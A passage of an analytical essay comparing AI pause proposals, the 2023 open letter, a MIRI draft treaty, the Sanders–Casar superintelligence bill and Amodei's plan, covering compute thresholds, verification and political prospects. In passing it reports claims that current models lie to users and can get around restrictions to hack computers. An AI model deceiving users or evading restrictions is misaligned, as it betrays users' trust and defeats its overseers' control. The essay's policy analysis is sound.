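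The breach is more likely to have changed what companies did. OpenAI paused some of its work because of it, and Pachocki's warning and most of the executives' support for a slowdown followed within about two months. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted Pachocki, who had written two days earlier, but it may have encouraged others. When insiders like these speak out, it is also harder to dismiss the fear as one held only by people who don't understand the technology.

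Money may also have mattered. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, suggested that slower development could please shareholders. According to the report, only 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. Amodei gave a different reason for the delay in November. He said that the next model needed stronger safeguards, and that no safety incident had caused the delay.

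The executives still prefer to talk about "pacing" AI. They may be avoiding the word "pause", as people in Grace's circle once discussed slowing down under other names. But "pacing" also describes what most of the executives want, since Altman has said it doesn't mean stopping.

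## Who wrote the AI pause and compute-limit proposals, and how careful were they?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about bombing data centres made the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, look like one of the less careful actors in the backfire argument. Since then, four of his colleagues have drafted an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI work. Their draft is more detailed than the 2023 open letter, Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown, or the bill that two members of Congress introduced in September 2026, and they are franker about its drawbacks.

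### Four proposals compared

The open letter was only about 600 words long. Its signatories wanted AI laboratories to pause for six months, during which companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. They presented the paper in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

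The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination between the companies, and agreements between countries.

| | Open letter | MIRI draft | Sanders–Casar bill | Amodei's plan |
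|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A non-profit | Four researchers at a non-profit | A senator and a representative | Anthropic's chief executive |
| Date | March 2023 | November 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Trigger | More powerful than GPT-4 | More than 10²⁴ training operations | 10²⁵ or more training operations, or a listed dangerous ability | Left to coordination |
| Duration | At least six months | Possibly decades | Temporary pause, permanent ban on superintelligence | A slower pace, not a halt |
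| Exit condition | None beyond the six months | Years of success in making AI safe, and other tests | A working department with clear rules | Left to coordination |
| Verification | Required, but no method given | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews | Federal monitoring and approval | Evaluators with employees' access |
| States uncertainty | Partly, by posing risks as questions | Mostly | Poorly | Amodei has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent |
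| Costs and safeguards | Lists no costs | Lists both | Safeguards, few costs | Main safeguard is outside evaluators |
| Answers criticism | Yes, within days | Yes, at length | Briefly | Answers the worry about rivals with negotiations |
| Lawful and honest means | Yes, though pranksters added names | Yes, but vague about force | Lawful, with some overstatement | Lawful, but he has a commercial interest |

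The marks of care are a little unfair to bills, because legislators don't write their doubts into them, so the entries for the Sanders–Casar bill are also based on what its sponsors said in public.

### The MIRI draft

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, but smaller ones would not. Anyone with more computing power than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and nearly five years to reach the upper one. A small company could therefore run modest experiments without approval, but it would struggle to build a large model in secret.

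Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, because Scher and colleagues don't think remote checks are reliable yet.

The draft would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need permission. A single invention can also cause a jump. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress. Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", and say they aren't excited about it. They think only thousands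 or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so officials could interview many of them.

They acknowledge that under the agreement the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and investors would lose money. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom. That reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly close.

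The evidence for the danger is weaker than the rest of the plan. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that even this would justify a halt. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers they cite, only 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. They also acknowledge that they won't fully defend their claim that AI companies are failing to make their systems safe.

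They are less direct about force than Yudkowsky. If sanctions failed to stop a country from building superintelligence, others could "escalate to other means at their disposal", which seems broad enough to include the airstrike he proposed.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' summary defines advanced AI as any system trained on 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the company would also have to submit plans before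 development and get approval before any public release.

A system would count as superintelligence if it either exceeded human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition would be awkward to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so the department would have to infer that ability from lesser ones.

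The first definition had already changed once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Whatever prompted the change, the later version is more careful, because a chatbot that merely equals people at programming, translation and law exams might have met the earlier one.

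People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve it permanently.

The bill would also outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, including a system's ability to automate AI research, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

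Sanders had introduced a much blunter limit on computing power in March. That bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Those laws would have to keep new data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment, and require union labour and local consent, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). These are reasonable things for voters to want, but most of them have little to do with losing control of AI. Under the bill, a company could also keep training larger models in its existing data centres. The September bill targets dangerous systems more directly.

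### What the threshold would cover

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover nearly all of the leading companies' newest models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many, and by mid-2025 the group had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. The European Union's AI law uses the same number, but it imposes extra safety duties on developers whose models cross it rather than a halt.

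Some capable models fall below the American bill's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both would be legal to train under the bill, but not under MIRI's threshold, which is ten times lower.

Casar has stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. A company that trains a small model to read X-rays would be far below the threshold. But the bill also bans precursor traits, and according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. If that applies to systems of any size, it could cover small models, and it might make it a crime for people to keep a downloaded one on their own computers.

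### Would the bill ban today's AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. The first trait on the bill's list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When its sponsors announced the bill, they said that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI, and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. So by the sponsors' own account, the ban would immediately apply to existing models.

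The sponsors might accept this. They think today's models are dangerous, and Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities. If so, they should say plainly that the bill could take existing products away from millions of people. Their press release describes the dangers of AI and the penalties in detail but doesn't mention that possibility. The ban on systems that can deceive humans could also affect existing products, since Scher and colleagues report that current models lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

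Reason also objects that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations, not only intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. That standard is sensible for someone who stores explosives, because experts agree on what makes them go off, but it is harder to apply to an engineer who can't tell in advance which abilities a new model will have. However, a ban limited to intentional violations would let a company avoid prosecution by not asking what its model could do.

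Third, the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI, only once and never defines it. Casar considers this process the main target. A ban on the capacity to accelerate research is much broader, because an ordinary coding assistant accelerates research too. People would then dispute what "greatly" means. In early November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as great acceleration.

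Some critics share the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

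MIRI's researchers give that objection some support. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause, while a pause by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The bill would require American officials to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would start first. Its supporters could reply that the United States will have trouble persuading China to stop while American companies race ahead. But if talks failed, Congress could not easily end the pause without finishing the new department or passing another law.

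Sanders responded to people who call him an alarmist by saying he would rather be one than "a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This explains why he would rather overreact to the risk than ignore it, but doesn't address the objection that the bill is badly drafted. Casar gave a better answer to people who prefer voluntary promises when he said that no other industry gets to set rules based on how much risk it is willing to take.

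The sponsors sometimes overstated their case. Sen. Bernie Sanders said scientists had been clear that AI is an existential threat, although the survey cited by MIRI's researchers found wide disagreement. When his office announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it accused companies of losing control of their technology almost daily and said none had taken meaningful steps to keep their promises to pause. OpenAI had by then paused part of its training for two weeks, though the sponsors might not have thought that meaningful.

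Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill under their own names, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, stated the uncertainty better than Sanders did, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he wasn't speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path.

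### What would a pause be for?

The bill's pause would give the government time to build a regulator. That is useful, but building one need not take as long as making AI safe. The department could hire its staff and publish clear rules while scientists still had no reliable way to control a system smarter than themselves. The pause could also be prolonged for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but the Senate took three years to confirm its first director because many Republicans objected to the bureau's structure. Lawmakers who wanted the AI pause to last could similarly refuse to fund the department or confirm its leaders.

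MIRI's researchers want time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They suggest lifting the restrictions once the field has a several-year record of solving such problems and experts agree its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want controls on misuse and a single project that all countries could monitor. These conditions fit the purpose much better than a staffing requirement. However, researchers can't easily prove that their methods work on systems nobody has built, so a strict government might never lift the ban.

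Some people would rather delay the pause until AI systems can help with safety research, because pausing now would leave researchers without an assistant that might do years of their work in months. MIRI's researchers think waiting is a gamble, because the first systems able to help might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the hardest problems. They also doubt that anyone could recognise the right moment to stop. If a system can already automate AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people use the system. MIRI's researchers accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for a longer one.

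The people who signed the 2023 letter had a simpler goal, which was to have experts write and audit safety rules. The six-month pause they proposed was probably too short even for that, but they did at least say what companies should do with the time.

### After the midterms

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Sanders and Casar hoped Democrats would make it a priority if they won the House and Senate in November. NDTV described the result as a "blue sweep", but the bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto any version that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

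He had told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He wanted to use that word for all AI because he thought "artificial" made intelligence seem fake, so the quote is weaker evidence of his views on superintelligence than it sounds. But he also said he wouldn't stifle the technology's growth, which leaves little room for a pause.

After the elections, Casar began to talk about a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. He thought it might attract some Republicans. That hope has some basis, since Sanders had attended an AI conference alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also notes that Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres.

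A narrower bill could also avoid some drafting problems. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), describes fully autonomous self-improvement as AI systems independently driving successive generations of more capable AI. Lehane says this isn't happening and that companies shouldn't pursue it until it is safe. Congress could ban this kind of self-improvement without banning any current product. But a company could then keep a few people nominally in charge while AI did almost all the research, so legislators would still need to specify how much human direction is enough.

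### What the mainstream proposed

OpenAI's policy became somewhat more specific in September, though not about a pause. Lehane wants mandatory national safety rules based on what a system can do, and shared standards for when to "slow or stop" development. He doesn't give a computing threshold for doing so, or say how long it would last or what would end it. He is far more specific about other measures, including four California bills on subjects such as auditors and gene synthesis, and acknowledges that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. OpenAI promises to slow or stop when the risk is unacceptable, but it would still decide what is acceptable, and Casar's objection to voluntary promises applies here too.

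Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, when they proposed flexible limits on AI's intelligence. These limits differ sharply from the Sanders–Casar bill, under which a system that surpassed people in most domains would already be illegal. A flexible limit could be sensible, since nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. But it would require an agreed way to measure intelligence and someone with the authority to move the limit, and a company that wants to train a larger model has an interest in raising it.

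By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two months later, Lord Hunt went further by calling for talks on a moratorium, though talks could begin before anyone had to agree on thresholds or inspections. By then, MIRI's researchers had written possible terms, with commentary and links to existing treaties.

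### Did careless authors take over the option?

Outsiders wrote the most detailed of the four plans, and two non-profits had proposed a halt before any of the leading companies' executives publicly supported a coordinated slowdown. So the claim that mainstream institutions left the work to others is partly true. But this supports the backfire argument only if those outsiders were careless, and the MIRI draft is the most careful of the four texts. It admits that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist, answers a long list of objections, proposes introducing the agreement in stages, and discloses that language models were used in drafting.

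In some respects, the least careful proposal was Sanders and Casar's bill in Congress. Sanders has run for president twice and Casar leads a large group of House Democrats, so both had reputations to lose when they took up AI. The bill's weaknesses look like the ordinary faults of hurried legislation. Its sponsors announced it about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and they changed a definition in it before introducing it.

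There is also little sign that the bill's sponsors started from a careless draft. Both the bill and MIRI's agreement set a threshold measured in training operations and aim for a worldwide ban, but those ideas were already common. The bill uses the European threshold, and its new department, company charters and list of precursor traits have no close equivalent in MIRI's plan. The bill would probably be better if its sponsors had borrowed more from MIRI, particularly the conditions for ending a halt.

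It is harder to say whether proposals became more careful once the mainstream joined in. The executives have mostly asked for less than MIRI did, so they have fewer downsides to explain, and they have left more of the terms to be settled later. Amodei's plan includes outside evaluators, a practical safeguard that the 2023 letter lacked, but his plan and OpenAI's both depend heavily on the companies they would restrain. A company that is vague about when it would stop may be admitting real uncertainty or avoiding a commitment.

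Another weakness of the comparison is that the texts are a letter, a conference paper, a bill and an essay, and a researcher has more room for objections and replies than a legislator does. A fairer test would compare the September bill with an earlier one on the same subject. Sanders's March bill is the closest match, and the September bill was better, at least in its choice of target.

### Threats and violence

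A few opponents of AI have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat that it linked to someone formerly associated with Stop AI, a group that uses civil disobedience to campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted a colleague who refused him access to money, and had renounced non-violence. It had told the police and warned the AI companies.

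In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and named people who worked in the industry. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the man had joined its online chat server but had no role in the organisation.

If the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive in the second case. These accounts contain no evidence that either man acted because respectable people refused to discuss a pause. By then, professors and company executives had been publicly calling for one for more than two years, and tens of thousands of people had signed a statement in late 2025 against building superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Someone can still despair when a government hears his argument and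 does nothing, but that could happen just as easily without a taboo.
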